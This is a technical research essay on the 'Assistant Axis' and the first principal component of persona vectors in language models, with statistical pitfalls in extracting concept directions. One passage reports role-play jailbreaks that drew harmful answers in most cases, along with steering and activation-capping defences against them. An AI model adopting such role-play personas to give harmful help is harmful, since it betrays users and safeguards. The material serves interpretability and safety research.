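| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 240 | 7 |

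Independent noise would need more than 200 components for the role vectors and well over 100 for the trait vectors, so both sets have shared structure. A comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of that structure comes from the roles and traits themselves.

All the persona components together account for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses. PC1 alone accounts for less, but this range doesn't show how much less. The table does set limits on PC1's share of the variance among the role vectors. In Gemma, four components reach 70% and PC1 is the largest of them, so its share is at least 17.5%. Its share is below 70%, because one component wasn't enough to reach that level. In Llama, the same argument guarantees only 3.7%. It is wrong to say that the Assistant Axis explains a third of the variance in a model's activations, because the 33.6% covers all the persona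 components and the Assistant Axis is not the same direction as PC1.

### Agreement between models

The three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so one can't compute a cosine between their PC1s. Lu and colleagues instead computed the cosine between each role vector and PC1 within each model, then correlated these cosines between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. The later components agreed less. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, and the two models correlate at 0.89. Gemma's PC2 runs from informal to systematic roles, and its correlations with the other two are below 0.61. On PC3, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma is nearly unrelated to both.

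So PC1 is unlikely to be specific to one model, but it could still be an artifact of the role list, because all three models answered the same prompts.

To locate the default assistant, Lu and colleagues collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, either without a system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They projected the average activation onto each component and rescaled the result so that the lowest score of any role vector was 0 and the highest was 1. The assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of this scale on PC1, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine components. PC1 is therefore the only one of the ten on which the default assistant is extreme, although the calculation of PC1 does not require it to be.

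### The Assistant Axis is not PC1

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference in means. With $\bar{x}_{\text{default}}$ for the default assistant's average activation and $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for the vectors of the fully role-played characters,

$$a = \bar{x}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Its cosine with PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models, and above 0.60 at every layer. High as that is for a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees. If we split the unit vector along $a$ into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, the lengths are 0.71 and

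$$\sqrt{1 - 0.71^2} \approx 0.70$$

About half of the squared length is then in directions that PC1 misses. At a cosine of 0.60, it's 64%.

The two directions differ because they answer different questions. PC1 depends on how the role vectors differ from one another, and the default assistant plays no part in computing it. The Assistant Axis depends on how the default assistant differs from the average character, and the spread among the characters plays no part. Suppose every character, from consultant to ghost, shifts the activation by the same amount simply because the model is playing someone. Centring removes this shift before the PCA, so it can't appear in PC1, but it goes straight into the Assistant Axis. (In practice the role vectors also include the "somewhat role-playing" group, so a difference between keeping and dropping the AI identity could enter PC1 too.)

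A candidate direction for honesty or refusal that lies entirely along the part of the Assistant Axis perpendicular to PC1 has a cosine of 0.70 with the Assistant Axis and 0 with PC1. A paper that reports only one of these cosines can make the direction look heavily entangled or completely separate, depending on which one it reports.

Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector for work on other models because PC1 may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama model in the table, they found that PC1 didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default assistant wasn't at either end. The contrast vector avoids this problem because it is defined to point from the characters to the assistant. But it does so even in a model where the difference between them is small or mostly reflects something incidental, so its existence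 isn't evidence that a model has an important assistant direction.

### What steering changes

Lu and colleagues first tested whether the Assistant Axis affects how completely a model adopts a role. They took 50 roles from the assistant end of the axis, such as researcher and debugger, which the models normally play while calling themselves AI systems. They steered the models along the axis at a middle layer and asked questions such as "What is your name?" In the debugger role, Qwen answered without steering that it was Qwen, a large language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

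All three models took on new identities more often under this steering. Qwen tended to invent human biographies, Gemma more often used non-human names, and Llama did both equally often. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

The other test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These produced harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the character. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate slightly, while steering towards it reduced the rate substantially, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless.

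A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only when its score on the unit vector $v$ along the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the score is above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and the formula changes nothing. Otherwise it raises the score to exactly $\tau$. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of scores in their role and trait responses, roughly the default assistant's average. Capping eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

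Steering with PC1 had similar effects to steering with the Assistant Axis, although Qwen invented human experiences more often and produced mystical text less often. In both models, capping along PC1 reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis did. The part of the axis outside PC1 therefore seems to affect behaviour, though the best capping settings also differed between the two directions.

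All of this evidence comes from dense models of 27 to 70 billion parameters that either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off. Lu and colleagues list frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models as untested. They also expect a single direction to describe the assistant incompletely, because the model may represent parts of the persona nonlinearly or only in its weights.

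### A base model has nearly the same PC1

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. They fed it the responses written by the instruct version and recomputed the role vectors and their principal components. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct version, and the default assistant again lay at one end of PC1.

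The base model only read texts in which another model had played the roles, so its input already contained every difference in vocabulary, tone and subject. The result does show that a model needs no assistant training to represent these texts along such a direction. It is consistent with an inherited assistant persona, but we would also expect it if PC1 tracked the style of the text.

Steering base models gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis from instruct models to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Both models wrote more about supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and much less about religious or spiritual purposes. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and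 colleagues conclude that the assistant persona mainly builds on helpful human characters from pre-training, and that associations such as being an AI came later.

### PC1 of personality traits

A trait vector is the average activation under system prompts for the trait minus the average under system prompts for its opposite. This calculation doesn't include the default assistant, but in Gemma and Qwen, PC1 of the trait vectors still runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial, which resembles the difference between consultants and tricksters. In Llama it runs from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter. Lu and colleagues take these results as support for their reading of the role vectors, since the traits at one end are those expected of an assistant.

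In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of traits and reached a different interpretation. They took 385 scales, such as warm–cold and vague–precise, from an online quiz in which volunteers had rated fictional characters tens of millions of times. For each end of a scale, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct played five characters rated near that end, each in ten scenarios, three times per scenario. A judge model kept the responses that clearly expressed the trait. The trait direction was the difference between the two ends' average activations at layer 20.

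PC1 accounted for 37% of the variance of these directions, PC2 for 22% and PC3 for less than 10%. The scales that contribute most to PC1 include knowledgeable–ignorant, factual–exaggerating, diligent–lazy and small vocabulary–big vocabulary. Those for PC2 include warm–cold, cruel–kind and joyful–miserable. Geng and colleagues call the two components intellectual competence and social warmth, and note that psychologists found the same pair in 1968 in human judgements of trait words.

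Both ends of every scale came from fictional characters, so this PC1 can't be a contrast between the assistant and role-play. It still has much in common with PC1 of the role vectors, which has analysts and examiners at one end. This may be because competence, precision and an educated vocabulary make up a good part of what looks like closeness to the assistant. However, the two PC1s come from different models and different lists, so comparing their labels can't settle the question. That would require extracting both sets of vectors from one model and computing the cosine between their first components.

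At least in this model, the trait directions still carry information about how people relate traits to one another after PC1 is removed. Using the same data, Geng and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of traits, first in the model and then in the human ratings, counting two traits as similar if the same characters score high on both. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.76, and it was still 0.61 after PC1 was removed from every trait direction.

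They then tested the directions on text the model hadn't written. They fed it quoted lines from 256 characters that they had not used to build the directions, and compared each character's scores on the 385 directions with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33. Among the worst cases, Denny Crane, a lawyer in mental decline who speaks with great confidence, scored as focused and precise, and Aladdin scored as studious because of his clever talk. In both cases the scores reflected how the character talks rather than what viewers know about him.

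### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

A model's assistant direction seems to vary with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the contrast vector separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

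A smaller sample adds noise, and noise lowers cosines. Two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886. If the noise in different runs is independent, dividing by the geometric mean of these two figures corrects for it:

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the gap. The correction can't remove errors that both runs share, such as a poor translation. Yoo and colleagues used a language model to translate and didn't have native speakers check the translations.

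Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one. The rank correlation between this closeness and a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was 0.77. The model also played roles less convincingly in rarer languages. The judge accepted 82% of responses as full role-play in the most common languages and 38% in the rarest. But the correlation stayed at 0.77 when Yoo and colleagues averaged all responses rather than only the accepted ones. Differences in how the tokenizer splits words accounted for part of the pattern.

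Chinese is an exception. It's among the most common languages on the web, yet its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one and is the longest of the 31 axes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks, perhaps because the model's Chinese developer trained it to avoid politically sensitive subjects. This is a guess, since they couldn't inspect the training data.

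Yoo and colleagues also projected each language's default assistant onto the English axis. In all 30 other languages, it scored below the capping threshold calibrated on English, so capping would alter the model's ordinary answers in those languages. They infer that the default assistant is closer to role-play in rarer languages. I would be cautious about that inference, because the activations in a language may share an offset unrelated to persona, and a raw score on the English axis includes it. A fairer comparison would first subtract the average of the role vectors in the same language, then use that language's own axis.

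Yoo and colleagues ran a translated jailbreak in nine languages while steering the model away from the assistant persona, once with the English axis and once with the language's own axis. The model gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with the language's own axis. Directions far apart in angle can evidently have similar effects on behaviour, at least for this one jailbreak.

### Identity, register, restraint or the role list

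These findings leave at least four explanations of PC1 open, and they aren't mutually exclusive.

PC1 may measure identity, meaning whether the model presents itself as its default assistant or as someone else. This interpretation is the closest to that of Lu and colleagues. The default assistant's position on PC1 supports it, as do the names and biographies that the models invent under steering. The roles nearest the assistant fit it less well. Consultants and tutors are human, and many of these role vectors come from responses in which the model never mentioned being an AI. If PC1 tracked only whether the model claims to be an AI, fully played consultants should be as far from the assistant as fully played ghosts.

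Register, the style and vocabulary suited to an occasion, fits those roles better. Consultants, unlike bards, write in the same explanatory prose as the assistant. In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's score. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the score high, while requests for a particular literary voice, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner experience lowered it.

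Yoo and colleagues add evidence from vocabulary. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates for each word a direction in the middle layers that makes the model more likely to produce it. In 30 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the assistant end of the axis was a bureaucratic plural, usually "recommendations" or "policies". The opposite end matched Chinese words for "eternal" and "forever", along with German erotic vocabulary. On the Chinese axis, the opposite end matched casual English words such as "really", "funny" and "guys". This evidence concerns the Assistant Axis, so it applies to PC1 only as far as the two overlap.

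Register can't be the whole explanation either, at least for the Assistant Axis. Steering made Qwen call itself Alex Carter at a strength that hardly changed its style. It still wrote ordinary professional prose, and its writing became strange only with stronger steering.

Emotional restraint is a plausible interpretation mainly for Gemma and Qwen, where PC1 of the trait vectors runs from calm to mercurial. Steering the base version of Gemma towards the assistant also made it describe itself less often as energetic or anxious. But in Llama the assistant's end is warm and supportive, and hermits, who are not typically excitable, are at the opposite end of PC1 of the role vectors from the assistant. Among Geng and colleagues' directions, joyful–miserable belongs to PC2.

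The choice of roles could also explain much of PC1's prominence. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the roles is fantastical and sits at a distance $D$ from the rest. The gap contributes a variance of $f(1-f)D^2$, which is $0.25D^2$ when half the roles are fantastical and $0.0475D^2$ when 5% are. The variance is about five times as large in the first case, even though the model represents each role the same way in both. With few enough fantastical roles, some other difference would become PC1. For a list of emotions, the first component tends to run from unpleasant to pleasant.

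The contrast vector depends less on which roles are drawn from a given list. Using 30 of the 275 roles, Yoo and colleagues obtained an English axis whose cosine with the published one was 0.964. When they used only five roles from the far end and a slightly different procedure, the cosine was 0.831. Neither result shows what would happen with a list compiled on another principle, such as occupations from a census.

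An experiment could separate identity, register and restraint by varying them independently. The model would write as an AI or as a human character, in plain or lyrical prose, and in a composed or an agitated state, which gives eight combinations. One of them is a furious human engineer who writes in numbered steps, and another is an AI that describes itself serenely in verse. All eight would answer the same questions, and judges would confirm that each response has the intended properties. With $I$, $R$ and $E$ equal to +1 or −1 for the two settings of each property, the average scores on PC1 then give the coefficients in

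$$s = b_0 + b_I I + b_R R + b_E E + \text{interactions}$$

If PC1 measures register, $b_R$ should be large and the other two small. A large interaction would mean that the properties' effects on the score aren't additive, for example because lyrical prose lowers the score only when a human character writes it. The Assistant Axis needs its own coefficients, and I expect $b_I$ to be larger there because the contrast vector includes whatever all the characters share.

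An easier check reuses existing responses. Another model rewrites every role-played answer in plain expository prose, keeping who is speaking and what they claim, and the original model processes the rewritten versions. If the ghosts then score close to the consultants on the original PC1, register produced most of the gap between them. To test the effect of the role list, the investigator can compute PC1 from a new list, such as one made up only of occupations, and compare it with the old PC1 in the same model. A low cosine would mean that the old component describes the contrast between professionals and fantastical beings, and that a concept direction's overlap with it is little evidence about the assistant itself.

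## Why candidate directions collapse onto the first component

A candidate direction for honesty may overlap with PC1 because honesty is part of what PC1 tracks. But the extraction method, choice of examples, prompt wording, baseline or sample size can also produce this overlap, even for a concept unrelated to PC1. In those cases, changing the responsible step shrinks the overlap, so investigators can usually tell the causes apart.

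To compare methods, suppose $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Style varies along $u$ with a standard deviation of 10. The concept moves activations by 4 units along $w$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Style has by far the most variance, so PC1 is $u$ or very close to it, but a good method should return $w$.

### Extraction by PCA

Some methods compute the concept direction as a principal component. *Representation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the activations within each pair of examples, normalises the differences and takes their first principal component as the "reading vector". It then uses the labels to choose the vector's sign.

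Write the difference within pair $i$ as $d_i = c + \varepsilon_i$, where $c$ is the concept's shift and $\varepsilon_i$, which averages to zero, is everything else that differs between the two examples. PCA subtracts the mean difference before it looks for variance, and the mean difference is $c$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(d) = \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon)$$

Im and Li object that PCA finds nothing in the ideal case, where the paired examples differ only in the concept, because the concept has already been removed. With imperfect pairs, PCA returns the largest remaining difference, which is often style.

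Whether this objection applies depends on a detail of the implementation. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a steering toolkit called EasySteer, offer two versions. "Diff PCA" works on the differences, as above. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its members, which leaves $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. These average to zero, so the centring step removes nothing, and the covariance is

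$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(c\,c^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon)\right)$$

In the ideal case, all of this variance lies along $c$, and PCA returns $c$. Otherwise, PCA returns whichever direction has the most variance, which may not be $c$. Suppose the investigator in the constructed example pairs texts at random, so that the two styles in a pair are independent. The differences then have a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 along $u$, while along $w$ the concept contributes only 16 and the noise 2. So even Center PCA returns $u$, although style is perfectly balanced between the classes. If both texts in each pair have the same style, the variance along $u$ vanishes and Center PCA returns $w$.

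Im and Li steered a Llama chat model on seven behaviours, including corrigibility. They added each direction to the activations in one run and subtracted it in another. For four of the behaviours, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the behaviour in each run. An effective direction produces a wide gap between the two percentages.

| Behaviour | Difference in means | PC1 of differences | PC1 of activations |
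|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 |

For refusal and self-awareness, adding a principal component had almost the same effect as subtracting it. Length may partly explain this, because the principal components had length 1 and were multiplied by at most 3, while the difference in means kept its own length. But length can't explain the plot of the corrigibility activations, where the two classes separated clearly along the difference in means but not along PC1 of the differences. The direction that separated them in that plot was nearly perpendicular to PC1.

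PCA sometimes does well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Xu and colleagues raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 51% to 63% with PCA and to 57% with the difference in means. PCA should do well when the concept is the largest difference within the pairs.

Small changes in centring matter so much that a method's name is a poor guide to what it returns. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of the *Representation Engineering* recipe that subtracts the average negative example from every positive one and skips further centring. This keeps the concept's shift in the calculation. They listed the words that best matched each direction for two concepts, and for both, this variant had the same top three words as the difference in means.

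To find out whether extracting a direction with PCA caused its overlap with PC1, the investigator can compute the difference in means from the same examples. If the overlap disappears, PCA caused it. The investigator can also run the same PCA on pairs in which neither text has the concept. If the direction hardly changes, it can't be a direction for the concept.

### Unbalanced examples

The difference in means doesn't look for variance, but variance magnifies any imbalance in the examples. If the positive examples score $e$ standard deviations higher on PC1 than the negative ones for reasons unrelated to the concept, then

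$$\theta = c + e\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1$$

because one standard deviation along PC1 is $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ units long. In the constructed example, let the positives be one standard deviation higher in style. The difference in means is then

$$\theta = 10u + 4w$$

Its length is $\sqrt{116}$, or 10.8, and its cosine with $u$ is 10/10.8 = 0.93. The concept's shift is all there, at its full 4 units, but the direction looks like a style direction. (If the investigator computes PC1 from these same examples, half of them positive, the imbalance tilts PC1 towards $\theta$ as well, and the cosine rises to 0.96.)

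Much smaller imbalances are enough to cause trouble. For a concept perpendicular to PC1,

$$\cos(\theta, v_1) = \frac{e\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sqrt{e^2\lambda_1 + \lVert c \rVert^2}}$$

which is already 0.71 in the example when $e$ = 0.4. With bell-shaped scores, a reader who got one random text from each class would find the positive one more formal only 61% of the time, so nobody is likely to notice the problem by reading the data. The same imbalance along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 would add only 0.4 units to $\theta$. A data set that is slightly unbalanced in twenty respects therefore gives a direction contaminated mostly by the one with the most variance.

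A linear probe can have the same problem. Im and Li show that when a probe's weights start at zero, the first training step moves them in nearly the direction of the difference in means. If training stops early, the probe therefore stays close to this contaminated direction, though longer training can turn it away.

Xenos and colleagues tested the effect of topic imbalance on ten concepts, such as "references to islands", from the steering benchmark AxBench. They grouped the instructions in its data into five topics by clustering their activations, and built two data sets of equal size. The balanced one kept the natural mix of topics, while the skewed one drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. A judge model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

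They compared the ordinary difference in means with three other methods. Grand-mean centring subtracts the average of all the concept means from the target concept's mean. An "oracle" does the same and then deletes the component along the planted topic direction, which it gets from the true topic labels. Contrastive covariance steering, their own method, uses concept labels but no topic labels.

With grand-mean centring, the score fell from 0.565 on the balanced data to 0.306 on the skewed data, and the steering direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. About 72% of its squared length was topic. The oracle scored 0.583 on the skewed data, slightly more than grand-mean centring on the balanced data, so nearly all of the damage came from that single direction. Contrastive covariance steering scored 0.543, which was 88% of its balanced score, and its cosine with the topic direction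 was 0.071. The planted direction needn't be PC1 for this to bear on PC1, since the algebra is the same for any direction along which the classes are unbalanced. (A skew that affected every concept equally would have cancelled in the subtraction, so the target's examples must have been more skewed than the rest.)

Their method measures how widely each concept's activations spread. With $\delta_c$ for the displacement of concept $c$ from the average of all concept means and $\Sigma_c$ for the covariance within the concept, the scatter is $S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$. For a target concept $t$ they compute

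$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \operatorname{average}_{c \neq t} S_c$$

take the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and project $\delta_t$ onto them. This keeps directions along which the target concept stands out and discards those along which the other concepts vary just as much.

The result depends heavily on the weight $r$. Suppose the constructed example had many other concepts, all with balanced style and the same spread. With $r = 1$, the covariances cancel, $A_t$ reduces to $\delta_t\delta_t^\top$, and the method returns $10u + 4w$ unchanged. With $r = 10$, it penalises variance along $u$ heavily, and the top eigenvector has a cosine of 0.05 with $u$. Xenos and colleagues chose $r$ and $k$ separately for each concept by cross-validation, and the chosen weights on AxBench ranged from 0 to 300. When they fixed $r = 1$ and $k = 32$ for every concept, the AxBench scores were 0.14 to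 0.19 points lower. So the method can remove an imbalance without labels for it, but it may not do so at the default weight.

Contamination can show up in the words a direction matches. For a concept about dates in computer code, the difference-in-means direction in Qwen3-8B matched "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the corrected direction matched fragments of date-handling code. A more decisive check is to rebalance the data, for example by having a model rewrite all the texts in one style, and extract the direction again. More data of the same kind won't help, because it will have the same imbalance.

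### Prompts that request a trait

Many data sets for concept directions come from instructions such as "answer honestly" and "lie to the user". The second instruction asks for dishonesty, and it also asks the model to stop behaving like its default assistant. Let $p$ be the shift in activations that comes with playing any character at all, and let $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ be the amounts of that shift under the two instructions. Then

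$$\theta = c + (a^{+} - a^{-})\,p$$

If both instructions move the model equally far from its default, $p$ cancels. This is unlikely for honesty, because an assistant mostly answers honestly by default, so $a^{+}$ is near 0 while $a^{-}$ may be near 1. The result is then about $c - p$, and the "honesty" direction points partly from role-play towards the assistant. If $c$ and $p$ are equally long and perpendicular, its cosine with $-p$ is 0.71. The same should happen for harmlessness, calm and other traits that developers train into an assistant, and their directions will then resemble one another even if the model represents the traits differently.

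A shift common to all characters affects the Assistant Axis but not PC1 of the role vectors, so a candidate direction probably has this problem if its cosine similarity is much higher with the axis than with that PC1.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives some evidence of how much the form of the request affects the extracted direction. He extracted directions for 36 behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour, five examples of it, or a ready-made answer. For a given behaviour, different prompt types gave clearly different directions, but these steered about equally well on average. A sizeable part of each direction probably reflects how the prompt elicits the behaviour. Braun didn't test whether that part lies along a persona direction.

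An investigator can test for a persona shift by having the model answer the same questions in the role of an irrelevant character, such as a gardener, with no mention of honesty, and then subtracting the default assistant's average activation. If the resulting direction has a high cosine with the one from "lie to the user" minus the default, much of the supposed dishonesty is just role-play. Using the same persona on both sides of the subtraction reduces this problem. An honest pirate and a lying pirate both differ from the default assistant in similar ways, so the difference between them contains little of $p$. The multiple-choice pairs that Im and Li used achieve something similar, since both members of a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end.

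### A shared baseline

Subtracting one baseline from every concept's average activation makes the resulting directions similar even if the concepts have nothing in common. Let $r_i$ be the average activation for concept $i$ and $b$ the baseline, both measured from the centre of the activations. Suppose all the $r_i$ have length $R$, $b$ has length $B$, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. For two different concepts,

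$$(r_i - b)\cdot(r_j - b) = B^2$$

because every other product is zero. Each difference has squared length $B^2 + R^2$, so the cosine between any two directions is

$$\frac{B^2}{B^2 + R^2}$$

This is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal and 0.8 when the baseline is twice as long. A long baseline is easy to get by accident. For example, subtracting the average over encyclopaedia articles from the average over angry chat responses captures the difference between chat and encyclopaedias along with the anger.

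Every direction in the set also has a cosine of $B/\sqrt{B^2 + R^2}$ with $-b$, which is 0.71 when $b$ and $r_i$ have equal lengths. If the baseline is the default assistant, $b$ nearly coincides with the Assistant Axis, because the average of many unrelated $r_i$ is close to zero. A hundred trait directions computed as "trait prompt minus no prompt" would then all seem to point away from the assistant, and PCA without centring would put 50.5% of their squared length on one component.

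Centring across the set removes the baseline exactly:

$$(r_i - b) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - b) = r_i - \bar{r}$$

After centring, PC1's share for the hundred unrelated directions falls to 1%, and the cosine between any two of them becomes $-1/(n-1)$, or about $-0.01$. Lu and colleagues centred their role vectors before computing the components, so a shared baseline can't explain the PC1 they found. It may still affect a candidate direction that someone else extracts relative to the default assistant and compares with the Assistant Axis.

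Centring also seems to make steering more effective. AxBench includes one set of concept-free texts that can serve as the baseline for every concept. Xenos and colleagues got better results in three models when they instead subtracted the average of all the concept means from each concept's mean. Their full method scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the ordinary difference in means. The projection accounted for 0.17 to 0.19 of that gain, so centring alone added roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. In a further test, the full method achieved most of its benefit with five to ten other concepts, and results got worse as the number rose from 20 to 50.

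A drawback of centring is that it changes what the direction describes. If ten emotions all make the model's text more agitated, subtracting their average removes the agitation, although it was a real part of each emotion. The remaining fear direction describes how fear differs from the other nine. Centring also does not correct an imbalance in one concept's examples, as the 46% drop in the planted-topic experiment shows.

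A shared baseline gives all pairs of directions similar positive cosines, even pairs as unrelated as fear and a preference for short sentences. To test for this, the investigator can repeat the extraction with a different baseline. If every direction changes in the same way, the overlap came from the baseline.

### Sampling noise

Even perfectly fair sampling leaves an accidental imbalance in a finite data set. If $S$ is the covariance of single activations within each class, the average of $n$ independent ones has an error with covariance $S/n$, and the difference between two such averages has

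$$\frac{2}{n}\,S$$

The error along component $k$ therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/n}$, which is largest along PC1. In the constructed example with 10 texts per class, the typical error is 4.5 units along $u$ and 0.45 along $w$. The concept's shift is 4 units, so a candidate direction with an error of typical size has a cosine of 0.75 with the style direction, even though style has the same distribution in both classes. The cosine falls to about 0.45 with 50 texts per class and about 0.11 with 1,000.

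Texts that answer the same question or come from the same conversation reduce the error in the estimated direction less than the same number of independent texts would. Pairing reduces the error when both texts in a pair share their style, because the style cancels within the pair and only the variation of the differences contributes to the error.

Braun measured how many pairs a difference-in-means direction needs before it stabilises. For each of his 36 behaviours, he computed the direction from 500 pairs in which the same question had two different answers. He then recomputed it from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the 500-pair direction was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Directions stabilised with fewer pairs for the behaviours that responded best to steering.

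These cosines are slightly inflated because each subset is part of the 500 pairs it is compared with. Even with pure noise, the direction from 100 pairs would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{100/500} = 0.45$ with the direction from all 500. If errors are independent across pairs, a measured cosine of 0.90 corresponds to about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and to 0.76 between the directions from two separate sets of 100 pairs. Braun's cosines measure the size of the error but not its direction. By the formula, the error should be largest along PC1 of the paired differences, which may not be the same as PC1 of the activations.

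Splitting the data in half shows whether noise explains an overlap. The investigator extracts a direction from each half, without scaling either to length 1, and subtracts one from the other. The concept and any systematic imbalance cancel, leaving only noise. If the noise's component along PC1 is as large as the candidate's, the overlap may be an accident. Collecting more data should then shrink the overlap in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When several concept directions use the same small baseline sample, they share its error, so each half needs its own baseline sample.

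### Concepts that belong to the dominant axis

Sometimes the overlap is genuine. The concept's own shift may have a component along PC1:

$$c = \alpha v_1 + c_\perp$$

Even with balanced examples, neutral prompts and unlimited data, the difference in means is $c$, and its cosine with PC1 is $\alpha/\lVert c \rVert$. For example, a direction for Geng and colleagues' scale from knowledgeable to ignorant should overlap with PC1 of their trait directions, because that component consists largely of such scales.

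The concept can also produce PC1 when the investigator computes PC1 from the labelled examples. If half of the examples have the concept, its shift contributes a variance of $\lVert c \rVert^2/4$. In the constructed example this is only 4, compared with 100 for style, but a shift of more than about 20 units would make the concept the dominant component. The top components of the true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark studied separated the two classes for much the same reason. A high cosine with such a PC1 is a good result for the candidate. The investigator can tell the two situations apart by recomputing PC1 from texts that don't vary in the concept.

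Whether an overlap is genuine can also depend on how one defines the concept. Angry people tend to write less formally. If PC1 tracks formality, an investigator could treat this as an imbalance and match the angry and calm texts for formality. The matched angry texts would mostly express controlled, articulate anger, so the extracted direction would represent a narrower concept. An investigator needs this narrower direction to show that the model distinguishes anger from informality, but detecting ordinary anger requires the broader one from the unmatched texts.

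If the overlap persists with matched examples, a different extraction method, a constant persona, a new baseline and a larger sample, it is probably a property of the concept in that model. The overlap doesn't by itself make the candidate redundant, because much of the candidate's length may lie outside PC1. But if the overlap does belong to the concept, removing the component along PC1 also removes part of the concept.

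## Measuring overlap against the right chance baseline

Before removing a concept direction's component along PC1, an investigator should know how much the two directions overlap and whether a direction computed from shuffled labels would overlap just as much. The answers depend on the overlap measure and the baseline. For example, a cosine of 0.2 with PC1 can be thirteen times the typical value for random directions but only half the typical value for directions computed from shuffled labels.

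### Four measures of overlap

In the constructed example with unbalanced styles, the difference in means was 10 units along the style direction and 4 along the concept direction. The standard deviation of style is 10, and that of the noise along the concept direction is 1. With the style direction as PC1, four common measures give very different values for the same overlap.

| Measure | Question | Value |
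|---|---|---|
| Cosine | How close are the two directions in angle? | 0.93 |
| Squared cosine | What share of the candidate's squared length lies along PC1? | 0.86 |
| Correlation of scores | Do the two directions rank texts the same way? | 0.999 |
| Cosine after whitening | How much of the shift lies along PC1, counted in standard deviations? | 0.24 |

Computing the cosine between the candidate direction and PC1 requires no text beyond what was used to find the two directions. The squared cosine is easier to interpret, because the squared cosines with a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1. A cosine of 0.2 means that 4% of the candidate's squared length lies along PC1. The cosine is also a sum over coordinates, so the investigator can print the largest terms. If one or two rogue dimensions supply most of the sum, it makes sense to drop them from both directions and recompute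 the cosine, as Timkey and van Schijndel did for similarities between tokens.

A small cosine can hide a large overlap in scores. Let $q$ be the candidate as a unit vector, $k$ its cosine with PC1, and $r$ a unit vector along its remainder, so that

$$q = k\,v_1 + \sqrt{1-k^2}\;r$$

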